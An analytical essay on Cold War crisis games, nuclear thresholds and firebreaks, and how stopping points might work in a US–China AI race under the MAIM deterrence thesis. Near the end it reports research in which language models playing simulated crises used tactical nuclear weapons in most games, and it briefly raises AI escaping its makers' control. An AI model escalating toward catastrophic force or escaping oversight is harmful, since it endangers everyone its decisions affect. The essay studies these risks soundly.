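# Firebreaks in Cold War Crisis Games and Bright Lines in AI Crises

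## Crisis games, thresholds and AI crises

In a crisis game, teams play governments in an invented international crisis while a control team runs the world around them. American officials, military officers and academics played many such games during the Cold War. The players rarely used nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) attributed this partly to fear of nuclear retaliation, and partly to worry about reputation and a belief that conventional weapons would work better. The players also treated a few other acts as points at which to stop escalating, such as Soviet and American soldiers firing on each other.

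Lines of this kind matter in a newer sort of crisis, in which two states compete to build very powerful artificial intelligence and one seems to be pulling ahead. Such a crisis may not contain any act that both sides would recognise as a place to stop. The Cold War games offer some evidence on how that recognition works, but its value depends on how people ran the games.

### The free-form game

An ordinary war game uses formulas to work out who wins a battle, and the players must put their moves in a form that suits the formulas. In a free-form game, as William Jones explained in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985), the teams write their moves in plain prose, and the control group judges what would probably have followed in reality. Jones had worked on such games since the mid-1950s at RAND, a research institute that the US Air Force funded.

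Play starts with a scenario, a written story that brings each team to a decision. The teams also get a book of facts about the forces and other instruments they control. In the Cold War games, Blue was normally the United States and Red the Soviet Union. Each team debates its options and writes down a move. The control group then combines the moves, adds whatever other countries, intelligence services and chance might contribute, and gives both teams a new situation. After several rounds, everyone meets to review what happened and what each side had thought the other was doing. Game time, the date inside the story, usually stands still while the teams deliberate and can jump by days or weeks between moves.

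The economist Thomas Schelling, who took part in many games in the early 1960s, described a typical scenario in an interview with WGBH. East Germans rise against their government, Soviet forces move in, and the Soviets decide they must take Berlin. The Western garrisons there, perhaps seven thousand Americans and five or six thousand French and British, now need rescue or reinforcement. Blue might send a column down the Autobahn with orders to keep moving and to shoot if anyone shot at it. The control team fed both sides false information about each other to make them more aggressive, but Schelling said this rarely worked. The players were therefore cautious even though the designers were trying to provoke them.

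### From RAND to the Pentagon

By the mid-1950s RAND had two rival games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs them from the archives. RAND's mathematicians built theirs hoping to test strategies scientifically. Its players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and they traded, made alliances and fought under formal rules. A table set the target's losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack at up to 60% of its capital and 40% of its population. One of the designers, Olaf Helmer, compared the human player to an "analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and produces decisions.

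The social scientists at RAND disliked this and made their own version, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each country played its government and could make any move that the referees found plausible for it. Players submitted their moves to the referees secretly and in writing, and the referees could leak all or part of them to the other side. Some players represented "Nature", which meant famines, riots, the deaths of important people and other events that no government controls. Three senior State Department diplomats joined the RAND staff for the last round, which lasted all of April 1956.

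Schelling complained that the designers of earlier RAND games fixed the limits of the war in advance. To study how governments search for limits, a game has to leave that search to the players. If the rules confine the war to Central Europe and conventional weapons, the players will keep it there, and nobody learns whether two hostile governments, left to themselves, would have found that limit, a different one, or none.

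The complaint can't cover everything that RAND did. The social scientists had no list of permitted moves, and even the mathematicians allowed atomic war. It fits the purely military games better, and Jones too remembered dissatisfaction with war games that left out politics. He also said that the earlier political games didn't treat military force properly. Jones credited Schelling with developing the free-form game to fix both problems, whereas Emery traces the political game to the social scientists. The two accounts are compatible if Schelling's main contribution was to bring soldiers and weapons into an existing kind of game, but that is a guess. Designers did come to let players decide whether to escalate. In a series of RAND games about three intense crises in Europe, players could choose limited war, with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or even general war.

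W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist on leave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced this form of game there. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who had worked at the State Department, ran the first of the games known as POLEX (for "political exercise") in 1958. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) admitted that the idea of grown men playing such games still raised eyebrows.

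Bloomfield's second game, POLEX II, took place in September 1960 at a country house in Dedham, Massachusetts. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes it in detail. The scenario, set one year in the future, was a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. Moscow had backed the rebels, and the government was asking Washington for help. Bloomfield cut the ten teams of 1958 to two, American and Soviet, each with seven people, mostly men with reputations in diplomacy or scholarship. The teams never met during play. All messages went in writing through the umpires, on red paper from the Soviet team, blue from the American team and white from the control group. The teams played four periods of moves over three days, and a long critique followed on the fourth morning.

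Bloomfield used fewer teams and separate periods for moves so that players would have more time to think about strategy and spend less of it on minor business. The addition of military advisers matters more here. Designers of political games had wanted a way to continue after fighting broke out, because the first shots tended to end the exercise. In POLEX II each team and the control group had an adviser, and the three advisers were ready to meet and estimate how the fighting would look after one day, three days and so on, so that the politicians could go on making decisions. If a game ends with the first shot, researchers can learn whether players avoid shooting but not where they might stop once it has begun.

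Both teams in POLEX II kept steering away from a military confrontation, so the umpires had to intervene. On the second night they moved the story forward thirty days and told each team that its position had eroded unacceptably, so that it would at least have to think seriously about sending troops. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire maintained afterwards that they had only sped up a crisis that was coming anyway. That may be true, but because the umpires intervened, nobody can treat the ending as one the players reached on their own.

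The Pentagon ran its own games, with players closer to real decisions. According to War on the Rocks, the SIGMA games on Southeast Asia ran from 1962 to 1967 in classified rooms in the Pentagon basement. Players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Hoover Institution. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day game in April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen people, on proposed American strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam. Some games had less senior players. According to the agency's *Sigma II-65 Final Report*, the players in July 1965 ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, along with civilians of similar grade, and games for senior or cabinet-level officials were usually held three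 or four times a year.

Two cautions apply to all of these records. First, Jones warned that free-form games do not lend themselves to strict comparison, because the same players learn from one game to the next and different players bring different approaches. Second, Americans played Red, the Soviet side. In April 1956 RAND's Soviet team consisted of an American diplomat and two RAND specialists, and Bloomfield instructed his own Soviet team to act as the Kremlin probably would. The records are therefore good evidence of where experienced Americans hesitated and where they expected Soviet leaders to hesitate, but the games could not establish whether Soviet leaders saw the same stopping places.

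### Thresholds, firebreaks and red lines

People use several words for these stopping places as if they were interchangeable, and they are not.

A threshold is a point at which both sides see a conflict as having changed in kind, not just in degree. For example, Schelling told WGBH that once Soviet and American forces in uniform and under orders fought each other, "that was war", and it hardly mattered how many men were involved. Red teams therefore preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops.

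A firebreak is a wide and obvious gap between two kinds of conflict, which makes it hard to slide from one to the other. The word comes from forestry, where it means a strip of cleared ground that a fire cannot easily jump. The usual example is the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons. An army can use more shells, then bigger bombs, then more bombers, and each step looks much like the one before, but the first use of a nuclear weapon looks different even if the weapon is small.

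A red line is a limit that one state announces, together with a threat of what it will do if someone crosses it. In his televised address of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. A state can set a red line without the other side's agreement. The line may coincide with a threshold that both sides already recognize, or it may be one that the other side finds arbitrary, in which case only the threat deters the other side from crossing it.

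A salient line, or bright line, is any boundary that stands out to both sides as a place to stop, even without an explicit agreement. The idea draws on Schelling's concept of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), an outcome on which people's expectations converge because it is conspicuous.

Without such a line, a conflict can still grow through escalation drift, a series of small steps, none of which anyone sees as the decision to escalate. In salami tactics, a state takes small steps deliberately, keeping each one too small to provoke the response that the whole advance would provoke. For example, if troops occupy a hut beyond a frontier, and the road to it a month later, the other side never faces a single move that seems worth a war.

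### What an AI crisis would be about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that a developer uses to make an AI model from data. The model weights are the numbers the run produces, and a thief who copies them has, for most purposes, stolen the model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or carry out research without help.

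An AI crisis is a confrontation between states over one side's progress towards AI that could shift the balance of power. For example, American intelligence officers might report a huge training run in China, or Chinese officers one in the United States, and their analysts might think the resulting system could give its owner a lasting advantage. The alarm would be about what the training run might produce in a few months, even though no army had moved.

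The best-known account of such a crisis is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It focuses less on AGI than on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might gain weapons that overwhelm its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure at once. Worse, it might find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, and deterrence would fail. Rivals also have reason to fear the project going wrong, because an AI that escapes its makers' control endangers everybody. A rival that expects to be helpless within a year has a motive to act before then. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that the United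 States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s for much the same reason.

From this they derive the thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they published in March 2025 and modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other whoever strikes first. The thesis is that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, by anything from covert hacking to missile strikes on datacentres. They argue that sabotage is relatively easy and defence is hard. Burying a large datacentre would take years longer than an ordinary build and push the cost into the hundreds of billions, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still sabotage the project. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to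 succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that it requires them only to recognise their shared situation, not to negotiate lengthy treaties. They also recommend measures to keep it stable, such as building datacentres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what triggers retaliation, which is the point that matters most here. Under mutual assured destruction the trigger is a nuclear attack, which nobody is likely to mistake for something else, whereas MAIM relies on states to judge when a rival's AI project amounts to a "bid" for dominance that warrants sabotage. A datacentre that trains a dangerous system may look from outside much like one that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services. They also want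 each side to know the other's escalation ladder beforehand, so that neither misreads a cyberattack as the start of something larger. But knowing the order in which a rival would escalate does not tell a government at what point that rival will refuse to go further.

Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation because it comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, so the target may well see itself as the victim of an unprovoked attack and feel bound to respond. It is unclear where the two sides would stop when one government is deciding how much progress it can tolerate in a rival's laboratory and the other is deciding how much damage it can absorb before hitting back.

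## The nuclear threshold in the games

The organisers of Schelling's first crisis game expected it to turn into a nuclear war. They thought a war in Europe would escalate so fast that everything important would happen at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, so they wanted to study the headquarters. Schelling also thought at first that it would be easy to bring a game to the brink of nuclear war. But he told WGBH that after many games, nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters. The wars that designers managed to start rarely came close to any use of nuclear weapons, despite the control team's provocations.

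Speaking from memory, Schelling gave more than one explanation. By the early 1960s, he said, there was already a tradition of treating nuclear weapons as very different from other weapons. He also thought that people who reach high positions in the US government are cautious, and that even in a game they couldn't bring themselves to do things they would think reckless in real life. They assumed that Soviet leaders were much the same.

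Caution alone can't explain why the players stopped short of using nuclear weapons. If it could, the nuclear threshold would have made no difference, because cautious players would have stopped before reaching it whatever weapons existed. But Schelling also described them as playing chicken. They tried to position their forces so that the other side would have to make the next dangerous move, in the hope that it would back down. They were willing to send an armed column down the Autobahn towards Berlin, so they were not avoiding danger in general.

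Games at the US Naval War College produced similar evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Naval War College war games* reports that researchers there found modern wars hard to start and very difficult to stop, and nuclear war even harder to start. Robert Wood, the college's dean of Naval Warfare Studies, said that if players kept postponing nuclear use indefinitely, national strategy would have to take account of it. Players who couldn't stop a conventional war still wouldn't begin a nuclear one, so they seem to have been reluctant specifically to use nuclear weapons.

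### Pauly's 26 games

Pauly's study is the best check on Schelling's memory because it uses records written at the time. He gathered the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. The opponent had nuclear weapons in only some of them. According to the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, he wanted to know whether the players were willing to use nuclear weapons and how they explained their choices.

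Game records are good material for the second question because they include the review after play, in which players defended their decisions. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that officials who declassify a game's papers hold back real facts, such as what a weapon can do, but have less reason to hide arguments about an invented crisis. Papers from real crises rarely show so much of the reasoning. Some players also went through real crises. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had taken part in games that Schelling developed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, and he remarked during the crisis that it showed how realistic the games were.

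The political scientist Nina Tannenwald had introduced the idea of "taboo talk", or statements that treat nuclear use as forbidden. Pauly then searched the players' statements for five kinds of talk, one for each explanation scholars had offered for why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Ludvik reports the following counts.

| Reason | What a player would be arguing | Games |
|---|---|---|
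| Deterrence | The other side would retaliate with nuclear weapons | 12 |
| Practicality | The military situation doesn't call for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Reputation | The country or its leaders would lose standing | 8 |
| Ethics | Using nuclear weapons would be wrong | 2 or 3 |
| Precedent | One use would make later uses more likely | 1 |

The ethical argument was rare, though the exact figure is uncertain because the review gives three games in one passage and two in another.

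A game could count under several headings. Deterrence was the only recorded reason in five games, and practicality was the only one in SIGMA I-64, the Vietnam game of April 1964. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so the records don't show whether any of them would have stopped the players by itself. Michaels (2024) notes in *Politically unthinkable* that Pauly also found players who held back because they believed the president opposed nuclear use.

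The records contain an argument about retaliation in only 12 of the 26 games. In some of the other 14, the opponent had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In others, the question of using nuclear weapons may hardly have come up. Ludvik gives the example of POLEX I, Bloomfield's 1958 game, which Pauly's appendix describes only as a "Poland crisis". If the Soviet army was putting down a revolt in Poland while NATO stayed out, as it had in Hungary two years earlier, no theory is needed to explain why the Americans didn't use nuclear weapons. The number of games that really tested the threshold is therefore unknown, and probably less than 26.

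Ludvik also objects that roughly a quarter of the coding is debatable, though not necessarily wrong. For example, Pauly classed a passage from the game EPSILON 72 as deterrence, but it begins with the players saying that they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the fighting, which sounds like practicality as well. He classed a passage from another game, DETEX, as ambiguous, although the players said that nuclear bombing would not have achieved its purpose. If both games counted towards practicality, its total could rise from nine to eleven, almost level with deterrence.

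So the order of the leading reasons could easily change. The finding that arguments from ethics and precedent were rare is much more secure, because Pauly would have had to miss a great many of them for it to be wrong.

### Fear of retaliation and the line

Players most often cited fear of retaliation as their reason for not using nuclear weapons, but the boundary between conventional and nuclear weapons may also have helped stop them.

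Scholars have usually given one of two explanations for why governments don't use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls them "rationalist" (mainly the risk of nuclear retribution) and "normative" (moral constraint). A salient line doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on what each side expects the other to do. A person with no moral objection to the bomb can still respect the line, perhaps because they fear retaliation.

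If the players feared retaliation in proportion to the damage they did, a very small nuclear weapon used against troops in open country should have worried them little more than a heavy conventional raid, and a game designer who made nuclear use less risky should have seen more of it. If they instead feared whatever might follow a first nuclear explosion, however small, making the weapon smaller would have changed very little.

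DETEX is close to an experiment on the nuclear threshold. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as low-risk to use as possible, but the players still held back. In the passage Ludvik quotes, they explained that the American policymakers in the game never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attack.

This is evidence against the view that players feared nuclear weapons in proportion to the damage they would do, because lowering the risk didn't lead to nuclear use. It isn't conclusive, because the players said the weapons wouldn't work, and someone who merely thought them useless would have behaved the same way as someone who dreaded crossing a line. Designers can also reduce a risk on paper without convincing the players. If the players didn't believe that small weapons were safer, one plausible reason is that they thought of all nuclear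 weapons as a single category.

The players in EPSILON 72 discussed whether political leaders would use nuclear weapons even in a larger war, and they doubted it. Nobody in the group was willing to say that the conflict wouldn't escalate after nuclear use, or that the United States would achieve worthwhile political objectives if it did escalate.

The EPSILON players' fear was more specific than a fear of retaliation, because they couldn't see where a nuclear exchange would end. An army that shells a town also expects retaliation, but it usually has some idea of how large it will be. The players could stop before the first nuclear weapon was used, but they knew of no later point where they could count on both sides to stop. If that view was common, the threshold held partly because there seemed to be no reliable stopping point beyond it.

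EPSILON 72 also shows that Pauly's deterrence category is too broad for the question here. He put this passage in it along with straightforward worries about retaliation, so his count of twelve doesn't distinguish people who feared a nuclear reply itself from people who feared that nothing would contain the war after the first use.

Other evidence suggests that fear of the opponent's weapons was not the only reason players held back. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, yet the players in SIGMA I-64 gave only practical reasons for not using theirs. (North Vietnam did have a nuclear-armed ally, so retaliation was possible.) In 15 more recent games about a conflict between the United States and China in 2028, American nuclear superiority did not enter into the Chinese teams' calculations about deterrence, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the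 U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*. If fear depended on the size of an arsenal, that superiority should have affected their calculations.

Players worried about the precedent nuclear use would set in one of the 26 games. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with the evidence above, because if players saw nuclear use as a boundary, we would expect them to say so and to worry about what would happen to it once someone had crossed it.

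Part of the answer is that precedent and a stopping place are different concerns. Michaels separates the fear of retaliation from what he calls an abstract fear of opening Pandora's box, in which one state breaks the taboo and other nuclear states later follow its example. A player in a crisis may care a great deal about whether the fighting will stop tomorrow but very little about what another government will learn from it in ten years. Pauly's category of precedent seems to cover the worry about later governments. The worry about whether the fighting will stop, as in EPSILON 72, was classified under deterrence.

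People also leave out what they take for granted. Michaels argues that scholars define practicality too narrowly, as whether a nuclear weapon is the right tool to destroy a target. Nuclear weapons are also the wrong tool for most political aims, so the option often doesn't come up in discussion. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* adds that people are bad at explaining why they made a decision. Both points are fair, but anyone can use them to defend any theory that lacks evidence. If nobody mentioned a line, it is equally possible that everybody took it for granted or that there was no line.

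Ludvik concludes more firmly that officials had not internalized a moral taboo, because the records would then contain clear references to it, and they contain almost none. That seems right about moral language, but a line can be salient without a taboo.

The players probably feared crossing the nuclear threshold in particular. Fear gave them a reason to stop, and they used the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons to decide where. This judgement relies heavily on two passages, from DETEX and EPSILON 72, and on the reasonable guess that other players thought as the EPSILON group did. It also implies that a conspicuous boundary won't restrain people much unless they fear what lies past it, and several games support this.

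### Games in which players used nuclear weapons

The clearest contrast is between RAND's two Cold War Games, played within a couple of years of each other. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' version but never in the social scientists' version. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both of them. The last round covered about two years of game time and ended with the outbreak of atomic war.

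W. P. Davison, who later took the social scientists' game to MIT, described how players quickly sensed the awful consequences of a bad move and could find the responsibility exhausting. Some had called for bold policies in lectures or articles and had criticised Western leaders as timid. When they had to make the decisions themselves, they were usually just as cautious as those leaders, and they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

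*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that players showed restraint in one game but not the other because of a difference in realism. Players who felt the weight of a decision held back, whereas the mathematicians treated mass death as a percentage and felt little. On this argument, if self-interest or deterrence were enough to restrain people, players would have shown restraint in both games.

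The argument is good but not decisive, because the two games differed in much more than realism. Each player in the mathematicians' game could look at the others' boards. The rules also seem to have rewarded striking first. For one class of attack, a hydrogen bomb destroyed half of the target's capital if the attacker hadn't yet been hit that year and the target hadn't been hit the year before. Otherwise it destroyed 30%. A player who expected a nuclear exchange therefore had a reason to start it, even without being emotionally detached. Emery himself acknowledges that the players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits.

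Whichever explanation is right, the mathematicians knew as well as anyone that a hydrogen bomb was a special kind of weapon. On their board, however, the consequences of using one were fixed and known, like those of any other move. Nobody had to wonder what would come next or whether the war could be stopped, because they could look up the answer in the table. The game lacked the uncertainty that seems to have frightened the players in EPSILON 72.

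Students crossed the nuclear threshold more readily than officials did. Ludvik reports that Pauly compared his officials and experts with undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, and the officials were much more cautious. The students almost certainly noticed the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They may have had less sense of what a government does after it has used a nuclear weapon, or they may have had nothing to lose by finding out.

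This matters for any attempt to draw a new line, because people may recognise a boundary and still cross it. Whether they stop also depends on the experience of those in charge and how they picture the consequences.

### Proud Prophet

Officials also crossed the nuclear threshold in Proud Prophet, a secret game the Pentagon held in 1983. The simulated war in Europe ended with a full nuclear exchange and half a billion deaths. The Pentagon has released its report on the game with much of the text blacked out. The fullest account is War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, which relies mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game; Phillip Karber, who helped create it; and the journalist William Langewiesche.

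Schelling proposed the game in November 1981 to Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, as a way of testing American war plans under crisis pressure. He also directed the control team. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran round the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins, partly because Weinberger thought that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved. Defence officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

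The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied armies then invaded West Germany. NATO's line held at first, although its northern end was weak. The Soviet side used chemical weapons on NATO air bases to reduce the number of aircraft attacking its tanks. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells.

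The Soviet team replied in kind, aiming to stop NATO's reinforcements, and the front stabilised. Both sides then went on to longer-range nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe. The point before this escalation looks like an obvious place to stop, since both sides had used only short-range battlefield weapons and neither was about to be overrun. American planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes, but the Soviet team did not.

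Both sides then used strategic nuclear weapons, which are built to strike an opponent's homeland, though at this stage they aimed them at military targets. The distinction between military targets and cities might have served as another stopping point, but it soon blurred because the strikes also damaged cities.

The boundary that lasted longest was around the two homelands. The continental United States was still untouched when Western Europe and Poland lay in ruins. War Room says the European Soviet Union was untouched too, but it also lists strikes on a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both on Soviet soil. The war had also spread to Hawaii and Alaska. This boundary had therefore been partly crossed before Weinberger ordered a general nuclear response, which meant massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

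No second stopping place held. The two sides used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither trusted the other. The Pentagon's report concluded that signals one side thinks are simple and clear are hard for the other to understand, even in a game. This fits what the EPSILON players had feared eleven years earlier. However, this is only one game, and Americans played the Soviet side, as they had in the earlier games.

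It is less obvious why the first stopping place failed. The American decision-makers were as senior as any in Pauly's games, and they could hardly have overlooked the threshold. They crossed it partly because they were losing the battle and partly because they were following a plan. NATO's doctrine at the time had three stages (direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response), and the American team went through all of them in order. Players in a free-form game of the early 1960s had to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons and then defend the choice to their colleagues. In Proud Prophet, NATO had in a sense already made that choice. When the front gave way, using nuclear weapons was the next step in the plan, and refusing would have meant departing from it.

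The biological and chemical attacks may also have weakened the nuclear threshold. The war had already gone well beyond conventional weapons before the first nuclear shell, so using one was probably a smaller step than it would have been in a war fought only with tanks and aircraft. This is speculation, but it suggests that a firebreak can weaken before anyone crosses it.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) notes that the war escalated much faster than the participants, including Weinberger, had expected. Afterwards, Weinberger and Vessey dropped several ideas from American strategy, among them early nuclear use and launching missiles on warning of an attack.

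Five months later NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that people sometimes mention alongside Proud Prophet. In the scenario, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, NATO commanders ask for and receive permission for limited nuclear use, the attack fails to stop the enemy, and they go on to a second, larger round. The staff wrote all of this in advance, so it shows what NATO planners considered plausible, but not whether anyone would have held back. Michaels points out that writers of nuclear scenarios usually assume the decision to use the weapons because they want to explore what to do afterward. Such a scenario can't count as a failure of the threshold, because nobody had the chance to respect it.

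### Language models at the threshold

Researchers have recently run crisis games with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then choose an action. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%, which would be 20 and 16 of the 21 if each match-up was a single game. These results differ sharply from those of the games American officials played in the 1960s.

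Panda and Reddie argue that crisis games played by language models produce data on the models and not on human judgement, and they think training explains how the models play. Published work on nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the texts that models learn from. Payne has suggested that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, is another cause.

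A smaller experiment gives reason to doubt both explanations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) gave language models a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let each side set its own aims. The states carried out some nuclear demonstrations but never went to war. When the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

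The same models therefore respected the threshold or ignored it depending on the task they were given. Adding weapons made no visible difference, but adding a goal did. However, each version had only a few runs, and the set-up differed from Payne's in a second way, because his models picked moves from a menu and these could write their own. League and Dawson don't claim to know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goal and the format of the moves.

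## Borders, the first exchange of fire and agreed stages

The players in Schelling's games had another stopping point well below the nuclear threshold, the rule that Soviet and American troops must not fire on each other. As he described it to WGBH, the rule covered only soldiers in uniform and under orders. If a sentry fired by mistake, or if "volunteers" without insignia did the fighting, both governments could still say they were not at war.

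Red teams got around the rule, which covered only two nationalities, by sending East German troops. East Germans could block the same road, and a clash with them might kill just as many people, but the Soviet Union would formally stay out of the fighting. The use of this loophole is good evidence that the players took the rule seriously, since they would have had no reason to get around it if they had felt free to break it.

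They had reason to fear what might follow the first shots. Carl Kaysen, who worked on President Kennedy's National Security Council staff, described the American war plans of mid-1961 in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. If a confrontation over Berlin became military and began to go badly, the plan was to launch essentially all American strategic forces at the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Kennedy and most of the people Kaysen talked to wanted the smallest effective response instead. But the garrison in West Berlin was small enough for the Soviets to overrun in a few days, so a firefight there could soon go badly.

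The garrison protected the city because of who its soldiers were. According to Schelling, American leaders tended to believe that the Soviets wouldn't dare destroy the garrison, because the United States would have to retaliate in a way that might get out of hand.

### The Autobahn and the Camp David games

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the main road to it was an Autobahn that ran 105 miles from Helmstedt, on the West German border. According to a CIA account of the crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff refined plans for military probes along this road in case the communists closed it. The column that Blue teams sent down the Autobahn in the games was this kind of probe.

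The column's orders, to keep going and shoot only if someone else shot first, used the rule against direct fire to put pressure on Red. Western governments claimed a right to use the road, so Blue did not think the column crossed a line by driving along it. Red could let the column through, which would concede that right, or shoot at it and take responsibility for starting a war. Red's best reply would probably have been to stop the column without firing, for example by demolishing a bridge, because Blue would then have had to decide what to do next. Both sides could use these tactics only because they agreed that opening fire was the dangerous act.

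Schelling said that acting promptly often mattered more in these contests than acting on a large scale. A platoon could accomplish a good deal if it arrived within twenty-four hours. After that, a government needed a company, and if it had no company ready within seventy-two hours, it needed a still larger force. He didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the first side to arrive can block the other, which then has to push it out.

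In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. On 22 August Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defence for international security affairs, invited officials to a game on the crisis (*Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, Nitze 1961). He worried that news of the game would do damage, so he gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". His proposed players included McGeorge Bundy, Henry Kissinger and Dean Acheson.

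The design emphasized what each side could communicate by its actions. It followed the usual free-form pattern, with four players on each team, but a written move also had to include the moves the team expected from its opponent and its response to each. The control team would give each side a different account of the result, because the two sides' intelligence would differ. After four rounds the teams would see each other's papers.

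The catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) dates this game to 8–11 September and mentions a second, played at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. Kaysen remembered playing Khrushchev at Camp David over a weekend, with John McNaughton as Kennedy. In the scenario, East Berlin rose up and West German police rushed to help the rebels. Kaysen and McNaughton in effect conspired to put down the revolt and restore the status quo, and they calmed the crisis no matter what Schelling, who ran the control team, introduced. Kaysen said this perhaps showed the limitations of war games, or perhaps only that he and McNaughton would have been better to have in charge than Khrushchev and Kennedy.

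Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, gives a slightly different account. She says the Camp David game ended close to the status quo, without nuclear war and with both sides thinking they had won, but that there had been "some level of conventional violence" between the two states. She and Kaysen may be describing different games, since he didn't say which one he played in. If she is right, players broke the rule against direct fire at least once and still stopped short of using nuclear weapons.

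In both accounts the players ended up roughly where they had started, as one would expect from Schelling's idea of a focal point. The position before the crisis was the only arrangement that both teams already knew in detail, and neither had to propose it.

I am reluctant to conclude much from this. Nitze warned that a single game could neither predict outcomes nor test policies. He also instructed the teams to find the best strategies consistent with each side's objectives, without trying to imitate real Soviet or American behaviour.

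The rule had a real test that October, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the new wall. According to *Living in the Question?* (Gould 2003), the tanks were armed and their crews had instructions to fire under certain conditions. The two governments settled the confrontation peacefully. The peaceful outcome is better evidence than any game that Soviet leaders also saw the first shot as a place to stop. But the standoff also shows a weakness in the line, because one frightened gunner could have crossed it without authorization.

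### Three RAND games that escalated

*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three European crisis games in which players were much less restrained. RAND set the games in the late 1960s, one each on NATO's northern flank, central front and southern flank. In the first two, Red changed borders by force or tried to change the legal status of Berlin. In the third, it exploited a quarrel between two smaller countries. The United States was at a local military disadvantage in all three.

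The Blue teams cared a great deal about borders, though not about the land itself. Nobody had changed a European border by force since the Second World War, so Blue thought the world would see even a small change as a sign that American power had declined. Blue would bargain only after Red had restored the earlier position, and was willing to escalate when Red didn't withdraw. Averch and Lavin add that Blue would have rejected even a complete withdrawal if Red had offered it to get Blue to negotiate, because the United States would then have recovered its position by Soviet permission.

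A border can restrain both sides until one of them crosses it, but after that it can make the crisis worse, because the side that has lost ground feels it must respond. Here too, only Blue saw the earlier position as the obvious place to settle. Red did not recognise in any of the three games that Blue would accept no other way out.

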